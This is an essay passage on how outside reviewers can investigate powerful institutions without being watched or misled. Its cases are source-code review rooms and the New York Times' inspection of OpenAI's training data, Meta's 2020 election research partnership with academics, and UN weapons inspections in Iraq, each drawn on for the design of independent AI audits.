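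District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him on 8 August. She held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' ideas about how to interrogate ChatGPT, so the settings and negative results were opinion work product. The authors had waived protection for the prompts they used in the complaint, but McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the waiver did not cover those they had kept back. In a separate lawsuit, OpenAI was seeking The New York Times' early tests of ChatGPT. The newspaper cited the reversal to the court in New York the next day, according to Law360's *New York Times Says Judge Nixed Ruling OpenAI Cites Ordering Discovery* (2024).

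The argument against the reversal is that it lets a plaintiff publish successful tests and hide failed ones. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, lawyers at Duane Morris, had made this point when discussing the magistrate's order. They read the order to mean that plaintiffs who relied on cherry-picked tests could no longer withhold the negative ones.

How much the failed prompts matter depends on the claim. Suppose lawyers try 500 prompts and five produce a long passage from a novel. Those five are enough to prove that the model can reproduce part of the novel, but a reader who sees only them cannot tell how often it does so and might think it happens every time. The rate in these tests is 1 per cent, and that is for prompts the lawyers designed to succeed.

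OpenAI can run its own tests and present them at trial, but readers of an audit report usually have no other results to compare it with. So although an auditor has good reason to hide her prompts from the company while she works, she has less reason to hide her failed attempts from readers afterwards. She could publish the number of attempts without the prompts, which would tell the company little about her methods.

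### The source-code room

Companies that must show source code to an opponent usually want a protective order, which sets the conditions of the inspection. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a model that parties can adapt, with an optional section on source code.

Under that section, the reviewer works in a secured room on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other machines. The room is at the office of the company's lawyers or another place that both sides accept, so she does not have to work among the engineers who wrote the code. The company must supply the code in searchable form, and she may not copy any of it onto another device.

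The company may watch the reviewer, "but only to ensure that there is no unauthorized recording, copying, or transmission". This limit could be very useful in AI audits. A guard doesn't need to note which file is open to make sure that nobody photographs the screen, and the reviewer could object if the guard started taking notes.

However, the limit covers only visual monitoring. The section has no rule about logs the computer might keep or who may read the reviewer's notes. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013) reports that the court in a patent case that year allowed Apple to insist that the other side's reviewers take their notes on an encrypted computer Apple supplied. The court also approved a ban on mobile phones in the room, and Apple promised a landline. How private such notes are depends largely on who holds the encryption key. Parties who want to stop the company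 from reading the notes need to add that restriction to the order.

### What the company can still learn

The company can still learn a lot from what the reviewer prints. Under the model order, she may request paper copies of limited portions of the code that she reasonably needs for a court filing, an expert's report or testimony. She may not print code just to read it on paper. The company produces the copies and numbers every page, so it knows which pages she has.

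Suppose she is investigating whether a video app copied a patented compression method, and 26 of her 30 printed pages contain the code that discards repeated frames. An engineer at the company could probably work out her theory from those pages in a few minutes. The order doesn't allow her to print pages she doesn't need, so she can't disguise her theory by adding 300 irrelevant ones.

The company can also object that she has asked for too many pages. She then has to persuade the judge that she needs them, and her explanation may reveal more than the pages did. In the Apple case, the court declined to change this arrangement.

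The names of the reviewer's experts may reveal her theory before anybody opens a file. Naming a specialist in one narrow type of encryption, for example, can give away a line of argument. Before an outside expert can see the code, the reviewer must normally give the company the expert's name, CV, recent clients and recent court cases. The company then has 14 days to object, and if it does, it must prove that the risk of disclosure outweighs the reviewer's need. Under an alternative in the order's footnotes, the reviewer need not identify an expert who has no current or expected job with a competitor. OpenAI can also approve or reject members of an assessor's team in many cases, but the assessor cannot appeal to a judge.

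These leaks do less damage in a patent case than they would in many audits. The reviewer prints pages mainly for documents that the company will read anyway, so the company learns her theory only some weeks early. The code is also a record of what the company has already done. By contrast, an AI company that learned an auditor's theory early could use those weeks to change the model she was testing.

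The model order also has an optional clause that protects secrets without supervising the reviewers. It bars anyone who has read the code from working on patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Courts use this to stop reviewers from taking what they learned to a competitor. An AI company with the same fear could ask evaluators to accept a similar restriction on their later work.

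### The New York Times inspects OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to build AI models. Finding out which articles they had used required searching hundreds of terabytes of text. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, as quoted in a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the Times and the Daily News. OpenAI proposed that the plaintiffs search the data themselves, in a room in San Francisco and on laptops that it would supply.

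The plaintiffs began the inspection in October, and both sides described the first few weeks in a joint letter to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang. By 1 November the News Plaintiffs had spent 27 person-days on it and found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, delayed other programs and shut down searches that were still running.

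OpenAI blamed the disruptions on the plaintiffs' consultants, saying they had overwhelmed the file system with "malformed searches" and that the problems stopped once they learned to manage the machine's resources. It had built the system for them and installed hundreds of software tools at their request, but they had also asked for programs to process sound and maps, and for some programs that did not exist.

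OpenAI could learn something about the planned searches from each request for software. Its explanation of the disruptions also suggests that it had learned something about how the searches ran, partly from its own investigation and partly from the consultants. Neither side's account in the letter mentions anyone at OpenAI reading the search terms.

In this case the search terms probably weren't very sensitive, because the plaintiffs were looking for their own articles and had already given OpenAI the titles, web addresses and full text. Their difficulties came from working on a machine that OpenAI controlled, and would have been much the same even if OpenAI had been unable to see their searches.

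### The search results lost in November 2024

On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) it had provided, according to a letter from the plaintiffs quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not its folder structure, and the plaintiffs said they had to redo much of the work. They also said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

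OpenAI gave a different account a week later. It said that a configuration change the plaintiffs had requested to the machine had affected a drive meant only for temporary storage, according to SENSI's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reported that the two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it.

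The accounts agree that OpenAI's engineers made the change and that the problem affected one machine, but they differ on whether the plaintiffs' request caused the problem and how much it mattered. OpenAI reasonably argued that the plaintiffs could run the searches again because the training data was still there, though someone had to pay the lawyers and experts to do it.

An auditor whose results exist only on the company's computer can lose them by accident. Rules against taking data away also stop her from keeping a backup at her own office. The company could let her send a neutral party an encrypted copy each evening that neither she nor the company could open alone.

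In October, OpenAI offered to take over some searches. The plaintiffs then told the judge that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data, and the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches for it to run. Having the company run the searches is sensible when the query is a list of newspaper articles it already has. But an auditor looking for evidence that managers ignored a warning would have to tell the company exactly what to search for and trust it to search properly.

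### What a judge can compel and punish

In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding that it had been able to search its training data and ChatGPT's output all along. They say OpenAI had already searched for their articles and that its witness, Vincent Monaco, admitted this in April 2026. The public version of their motion blacks out most of the relevant testimony, so outsiders can't check the claim. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen news*, 2026). In August OpenAI told the court that it hadn't misrepresented its ability to search or broken an order to preserve evidence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

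Whoever is right, the plaintiffs could pursue the question in ways that an AI auditor can't. Monaco testified in April because Wang had found him poorly prepared at his first deposition, or interview under oath, and ordered a second. METR had to rely on OpenAI's attestation that it was missing no critical steps from the early part of the Hugging Face incident, and could not make an employee explain under oath how the company knew.

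A judge can also order a company to preserve evidence, and can penalize it for disobeying. In May 2025 Wang's order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for their deletion or privacy law might require it. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after the order.

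The court also had some control over redaction. In December 2025, OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations under a court order, after using an AI tool to make about 19 billion redactions. OpenAI has defended its limits on sharing conversations as protecting users' privacy, which is a serious concern. According to the plaintiffs' motion, Wang questioned how so many redactions were possible and called the result "unusable".

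In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the copying of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An auditor who could test only the current model would see its output with the filter in place, while the older logs show what ChatGPT produced before OpenAI added the filter.

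The plaintiffs want Wang to go further and treat the missing evidence as evidence against OpenAI. They have asked the court to find, and to tell the jury, that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" use of their articles. If courts impose such penalties reliably, a company gains little by withholding damaging records. An AI auditor can warn readers that her data was incomplete, but she can't make withholding records worse for the company than disclosing them.

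A contract for an AI audit could adopt several features of court inspections without involving a judge. It could limit the purpose of monitoring, put the auditor in a room away from the people she is investigating, and forbid the company from reading her notes. It could also treat her choice of documents as private, as the judges did in Sporck, and restrict her later work for competitors. None of these terms would require the company to give her any of its secrets.

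Enforcement would be harder. An auditor might never learn that someone had read her notes, and if she found out, she would have to sue a company she hoped to visit again. Litigation is also slow and expensive. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it was still arguing about access to evidence more than two and a half years after it sued OpenAI. By comparison, METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack within a month of starting.

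## Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election

Seventeen academics studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Only Meta's employees could access users' private data, so those employees had to run the analyses, whereas the newspapers' lawyers at OpenAI could type their own searches. The academics could ask almost nothing without Meta knowing, but they had more control over what they published than METR had at OpenAI.

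Meta, then called Facebook, and 17 academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes, including polarisation. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. Science and Nature published the first four of about 16 planned papers in July 2023.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He published his conclusions in a report in Science, *Independence by Permission*, and explained them in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

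### Who controlled what

King and Persily announced the partnership's terms in 2020 on behalf of Social Science One, a body set up to help academics use Facebook's data. The table combines their announcement with Wagner's account and the terms given in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the partnership's first four papers.

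| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and design | Designed the studies with Meta's researchers and had the final say on the analysis plans | Could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds, and wouldn't test newly invented features |
| Private user data | Saw only protected versions, such as de-identified data or totals | Held the raw data |
| Code | Helped to write and check it, and watched some of it run by screen share | Ran it on the raw data |
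| Text | Lead academic authors had the final say | Supplied co-authors but could not block a result |
| Cuts | Could not override privacy or legal limits | Could object if a paper endangered users' privacy or broke a law or legal agreement |
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |

Wagner explained that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. These academics turned down Meta's money to avoid any financial tie, so they had to rely on Meta's staff to handle the data, which put their independence at greater risk in another way.

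Meta's power to object on privacy grounds was narrower than OpenAI's power to remove almost any non-public fact from METR's report. But privacy can justify many objections when the research is about what people say to their friends. Some of the academics wanted to read posts closely to study hateful language or coordinated campaigns. Meta was more willing to share totals than individual posts, and Wagner thought the company was worried about public relations as well as privacy.

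The project also restricted what Meta's researchers could tell their employer. Meta's executives were supposed to see the results of the first four papers only a few weeks before publication, whereas OpenAI saw METR's findings draft by draft. The rule was later loosened so that when an academic wanted to present unpublished findings at a conference, Meta's privacy team would check the slides, and Meta's researchers could then share findings inside the company. An AI company could adopt the original rule by letting a few engineers help an auditor while forbidding them to tell managers what she had found, but outsiders would have trouble checking that the engineers complied.

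Meta also supplied some of the definitions. Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's software to estimate whether each user leaned left or right, and relied on Facebook's list of accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. Heiss and Freiling (2026) warn in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that a platform can define a concept in its own way and then share only the data that fits. Nyhan and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing the software's estimates with what users said about their own politics.

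### Wagner's verdict

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". He thought the academics couldn't have done them without Meta, because the studies involved changing what people saw on Facebook and then surveying the same people several times. The two sides often disagreed about methods. Meta's researchers offered advice freely, and the academics decided whether to take it.

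Wagner nevertheless concluded that the project was not a model for future work, because the academics were independent only by Meta's permission. The company had decided which kinds of experiments to allow and what data to provide. He wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", according to a press excerpt collected by the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

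He argued that truly independent researchers would not rely entirely on the company for funding, would have the raw data, would learn from insiders how the platform works, and would be able to guide the order of the work. Meta's partnership did not meet the first two conditions. The academics learned a great deal about the platform and agreed to the order of the papers, but Meta influenced both what they learned and the order.

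Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first. They had told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects, and many of the headlines in July 2023 suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The team could have started with a broad study of how information spreads on Facebook, but that was a much larger job, and experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal. Wagner thought the evidence was consistent with Meta's researchers choosing the order either to protect the company's image or for these practical reasons.

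He also doubted that academics elsewhere could copy the arrangement. The American team could refuse Meta's money because its members had other funds for research assistants and a public relations firm. Researchers in many countries have no such funds, so a rule against taking the company's money might exclude them.

### Data the academics didn't know about

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything else. If the answer to a narrow question was no, they would say only that, even if they knew of another dataset that would have worked.

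Wagner saw one incident that fitted this description. The academics leading a paper in Science had wanted data on who was connected to whom, but Meta had refused to provide it for individual users. After the journal accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had the data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data.

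Wagner says he can't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But it shows why a right to ask for data is less useful to someone who doesn't know what the company has. The academics had identified the right subject and still missed a usable dataset. Investigators had learned from the message board at OpenAI that transcripts were missing, but the academics had no comparable record pointing them to the other network data.

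A company could reduce this problem by giving researchers a list of its datasets, including those it won't share. Wagner suggested legal protection for the company's own researchers so that they could speak more openly about what they know. He considered them good social scientists working under constraints.

### What preregistration protects against

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan with a public registry before they see the results. The plan sets out what they will measure and how they will analyse it, which stops them from trying many analyses and reporting only the ones they like. They may keep the plan sealed for a while. *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) reports that the Meta project released its plans when it published the papers.

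Nyhan and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the others. The researchers had named eight main measures of political attitudes in advance, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them.

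If the change had no effect and each of the eight measures had an independent 5 per cent chance of showing one by accident, there would be a 34 per cent chance of at least one false result. The team also planned 272 comparisons among subgroups, such as people with strong or moderate views, and about 14 of these would have seemed significant by chance. A researcher without a plan could have presented one of the 14 as a discovery. Nyhan and colleagues had to account for all 272, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

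Preregistration also makes it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome result, because readers can compare the paper with the plan. But Heiss and Freiling point out that a company may already have influenced the questions or the data before anyone writes the plan. In 2023, the University of Michigan's data archive, ICPSR, released de-identified data from the project (*Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023). Other researchers can use it to look for mistakes in the analysis, but they can't check data that Meta never supplied.

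A preregistered plan binds the researchers but doesn't stop the company from changing its product. Anyone who reads the plan also learns what the researchers will measure. Sealing the plan hid it from the public, but Meta's researchers had helped to write it. A dishonest company in that position would have the same advantage as the lender who knows which applicants the auditor will check. An auditor could preregister without this risk by lodging a sealed plan that the company can't read until she has finished her tests.

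Preregistration also does not control how a company describes the results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal Science both objected to his interpretation. Wagner thought Clegg was refuting a claim nobody serious had made, since American polarisation is much older than Facebook. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

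The experiment is strong evidence on a narrow question. It had enough participants to detect fairly small changes in attitudes, so its null result is more informative than a clean report from an auditor who would probably have missed the problem. But it lasted only three months, around an election, when people's views may be especially hard to shift. It also tested only a reduction in contact with like-minded sources, and Nyhan and colleagues note that an increase might have had a larger effect. They also could not measure the effect of using Facebook for years beforehand.

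A later experiment on X didn't depend on such a partnership. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 users in 2023 and found effects that persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. The platform and year were different, so this doesn't refute the Facebook results, but it makes Clegg's broad reading of them seem less justified.

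### The news-feed experiment

The most serious dispute concerned another of the four papers, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, his team gave a random group of Facebook users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses the order. The chronological feed didn't significantly change users' polarisation or political knowledge, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). But the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed, which suggested that the algorithm was usefully filtering it out.

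During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about the election. The paper didn't report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argued that, because of these changes, the researchers had compared the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm.

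They tested this with a separate Meta dataset on how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24 per cent lower than in the rest of the surrounding year. They concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the difference Guess's team had found.

A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would have shown 22 to 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, compared with the published 40.9 per cent. If the chronological feed contained 100 units of such content, the algorithmic feed in the experiment contained about 59. If the temporary changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units, or 22 per cent less than the chronological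 feed. But the stricter period covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the cut applied only on those days, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68 units, or 32 per cent less.

This calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that the 24 per cent figure applies to both studies. The second assumption is doubtful, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess's team counted posts by users with at least two reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also had no control group. Untrustworthy outlets may have lost some of their share because people turned to mainstream news after the election. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of election misinformation could also have hidden part of the algorithm's effect.

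Meta also changed the feed more than once during the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), whose author co-wrote a leaked congressional memo, describes 12 of the 63 measures. One demoted posts whose keywords matched claims of voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November. Meta withdrew several others in early December and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The control group therefore saw at least two versions of the algorithm, and the 24 per cent figure is an average across them.

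This criticism probably applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources. Both of its groups used the algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures should have affected them similarly.

Guess and his co-authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. They stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They defended their measurement, but readers couldn't learn from the paper's general warning that the ranking system had changed during the study. Science's editors published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent.

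### Whether Meta changed the feed because of the study

There is no good evidence that Meta changed its algorithm because it was being studied. It had an obvious reason to suppress false claims about the election even without a study, and it had said publicly that it was changing the algorithm. The drop also appeared in data on Facebook users generally. Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse Meta of changing its algorithm to look better, and say only that companies "could conceivably" do this when they know about a study.

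The episode does show a gap in disclosure. Wagner told Holden Thorp, Science's editor-in-chief, that the researchers hadn't widely discussed the changes. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming. Both statements could be true if Meta announced the changes publicly and nobody considered what they meant for the experiment. The academics could have asked, since they knew, or could have known, that emergency measures existed. But Meta supplied 12 of the paper's co-authors and could much more easily find out what had changed and when. It gave the full list of measures and dates to the congressional committee investigating the Capitol attack, but the public still hasn't seen it.

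Bagchi and colleagues worked without Meta's oversight, but they could challenge the paper only because Meta had chosen to release the second dataset. Meta hasn't updated that dataset since 2022.

A dated log of changes to the algorithm would have let Guess's team analyse the weeks before and after each change separately. An AI auditor needs the same kind of log if the company may update a model while she is testing it. The dates alone wouldn't prove why the company made a change, but she could compare them with the dates of her own queries.

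## Weapons inspections in Iraq and the presence of minders

Outsiders still can't compare what Meta showed the academics with everything it held. In Iraq, such a comparison became possible after the March 2003 invasion removed the government that had controlled the evidence.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq until December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked there from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, made up of more than 1,200 American and British experts, could search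 wherever it liked, according to the Acronym Institute.

### What Iraq hid from 1991 to 1995

In 1991 Iraq admitted only to biological weapons research at a single site, although it had produced biological agents in bulk at other sites. Before the inspectors arrived, Iraq cleaned the production sites, removed documents, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

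One of these sites was Al Hakam, where Iraq had made bacterial weapons. Iraq described it as a future factory for vaccines or for protein grown from microbes. Inspectors first went there in September 1991 and returned in each of the next three years. They noticed air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings and a weak commercial case for the protein. But the one outside laboratory that analysed their samples got negative results, and the factory lacked the safety barriers they thought anyone making dangerous germs would need. Iraq had worked to lower safety standards than the inspectors were used to.

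At Al Dawrah, a foot-and-mouth disease vaccine plant, the inspectors saw equipment that could have produced biological agents. They concluded that the plant was legitimate because Iraq hadn't altered its original design, and they took no samples before 1995. Iraq later admitted producing an agent there too.

UNSCOM made its breakthrough by looking at imports. It learned that Iraq had bought large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and had no good explanation for them. Iraq admitted to production at Al Hakam in July 1995, and at Al Dawrah and a third site after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his military industries, fled to Jordan in August. The import data gave the inspectors a second source, as the message board did in the OpenAI inquiry.

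Little of this concealment was an observer effect. Iraq had hidden most of the evidence before the inspectors arrived, and the inspectors also missed things because of their own assumptions and limited sampling. Escorts may have helped keep the cover stories consistent, but UNMOVIC's account of these sites doesn't mention escorts.

### Minders and the secrecy of targets

Iraqi officials, known as minders, escorted the inspectors in both periods. In 2003 they flew with inspectors in helicopters, accompanied them around sites and sat in on interviews. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that there had often been as many as five minders per inspector, until Iraq agreed in January to keep the ratio to about one to one. One escort is enough to get a locked door opened, but having five also let Iraq track which rooms each inspector entered, what she sampled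 and whom she questioned.

In the 1990s Iraq also challenged visits to "sensitive" sites, denied access to some presidential sites and for a time banned American inspectors, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. The ban was a cruder way to control who inspects than OpenAI's power to approve members of an assessor's team. But Iraq had some reason to suspect the inspectors, because UNSCOM relied on staff and equipment lent by governments, and many people thought it was under American influence.

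Iraq would have gained more from learning the inspectors' targets in advance, because it could then have cleared a site before they arrived. To guard against eavesdropping, the inspectors encrypted some of their communications between Baghdad and New York, sent the most sensitive material by messenger, and had their Baghdad headquarters wired to make interception harder. When UNSCOM evacuated the city in October 1998, it destroyed the hard drives that it couldn't remove from its computers. Although Iraq could follow the inspectors around, they kept their plans and notes on their own equipment. METR's investigators, by contrast, worked through OpenAI's models.

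These precautions seem to have worked in 2002 and 2003. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Iraq may still have known of some, since a host with advance knowledge would try to hide it.

Iraq could also guess some of the targets. On 5 February Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had suggested to the Security Council that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. His evidence included satellite images of a munitions depot where analysts thought they could see chemical decontamination trucks. Blix replied that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He added that Iraq would certainly have expected inspectors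 to visit the depot because it had declared the site. Iraq therefore didn't need a leak to prepare for a visit, just as Meta didn't need one to guess which keywords Japanese regulators would search for.

### Private interviews under Resolution 1441

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview. They could choose where and how to hold interviews, take interviewees and their families out of Iraq, and decide for themselves whether to exclude Iraqi observers. An earlier American and British draft, reproduced by the University of Cambridge, would have required every interview to take place without observers.

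The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but the inspectors still needed each scientist to agree to a private interview. According to a corrected statement from the IAEA (2003), UNMOVIC had made 16 such requests to 13 people by 28 January 2003 and had not held any private interviews. Several people came but insisted on having a witness. In another case, the interviewee refused to talk alone, so the IAEA held the interview with an Iraqi official in the room.

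On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews with UNMOVIC. The first three took place on 6 and 7 February, just before Blix returned to Baghdad for talks, and all three interviewees had previously refused. The timing suggests that the government had a good deal of influence over what looked like personal decisions.

More people agreed to private interviews as war approached. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week, according to Blix's briefing that day (reproduced by Al-Bab). By the time the inspectors left, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Some of the others did not take place because the scientist wanted to record the conversation.

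Reuters reported that inspectors believed minders and tape recorders inhibited the scientists. Yet scientists asked for them. Either could protect a scientist, whether or not he had secrets, because after four hours alone with inspectors he couldn't prove to his government that he had revealed nothing.

Private interviews also weren't secret. Saddam Hussein's science adviser, General Amer al-Saadi, announced at a news conference that a scientist had agreed to talk, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003). If inspectors had turned up at an undeclared laboratory the next morning, the government could probably have guessed who had told them about it. Blix thought interviews abroad might give better assurance against outside influence. He said on 7 March that he would request some shortly, but the inspectors left Iraq 11 days later.

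The scientists' refusals revealed little about whether Iraq had weapons, because a frightened scientist with nothing to hide had much the same reason to refuse as one who knew where the weapons were. The interviews that scientists accepted weren't fully reassuring either. Blix told the Security Council in June that Iraq's totalitarian regime had cast a shadow over the credibility of all interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

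### What investigators found after the invasion

UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. It found some empty chemical warheads and ruled that the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had declared, exceeded the permitted range. Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. But Iraq couldn't account for many of its old weapons, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, Blix warned the Council against drawing any conclusion about whether the agent existed.

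The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles either. Its first head, David Kay, reported remnants of old programmes and a network of secret laboratories, but no weapons. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* quotes him telling the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, concluded that October that Saddam Hussein had no such weapons but wanted to acquire them, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004).

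The Survey Group had far better access than the UN inspectors, but its work also had limits. It detained many scientists, and Duelfer later called some of their questioners "inexperienced and uninformed", according to Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005). The Washington Times (2004) reported that he also couldn't say definitively whether Iraq had moved weapons materials abroad before the war. Still, so many people with so much freedom to search would have been unlikely to miss a large stockpile inside Iraq.

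Iraq had probably destroyed most of the missing weapons in 1991. It had at first kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to an UNSCOM presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It later said it had secretly destroyed them that summer. Because it had also destroyed records, it had little evidence when it finally wanted people to believe this.

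In early 2003 Iraq dug up bombs to try to prove its claim that it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. These excavations accounted for 104, and UNSCOM had already dug up 24, for a total of 128, or 82 per cent. This was good evidence that Iraq had destroyed most of the bombs, but not of how much biological agent it had made. Even the Survey Group, which had free access throughout the country, found that Iraq had not fully accounted for the nerve agent VX.

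People had good reason to distrust Iraq in 2003, because it had lied for years and similar evasions had once concealed real weapons. But by then it had other reasons to be evasive. It suspected the inspectors of gathering intelligence for its enemies, and its scientists had reason to fear their own government. Obstruction is evidence of guilt only if guilty auditees obstruct more often than innocent ones, and even then it may be weak evidence. SIPRI lists three premises for the invasion: that Iraq had banned weapons, that it was developing more, and that it had allegedly failed to comply with its disarmament obligations.

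Obstruction made the inspectors' failure to find weapons less reassuring, because it lowered their chance of finding any that existed. The inspectors partly offset this by following tips from foreign intelligence agencies. One tip led to a private home containing documents about uranium enrichment, but others led to sites with no banned items. Finding nothing at these sites was more informative than finding nothing at randomly chosen sites, because it tested the accusers' own leads.

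An auditee can get a clean report and then change its behaviour. Iraq kept its missiles within UNSCOM's technical limits while inspectors were present, then developed the Al Samoud 2 after they left in 1998, much like the lender that swaps its model after an audit.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting a site without exposing everything on it. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and inspectors then negotiate how much they may see, an arrangement called managed access. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the steps. The procedure was still largely theoretical when Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a request as "uncharted territory".

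1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The accused state receives this request at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
2. The two sides agree on a perimeter around the site. The accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can search some departing vehicles but not people or their private cars.
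3. The accused state briefs the inspectors and points out anything it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors write a plan and show it to their hosts.
4. The accused state must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether particular banned substances or their traces are present. It can also restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings, but they choose which ones. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
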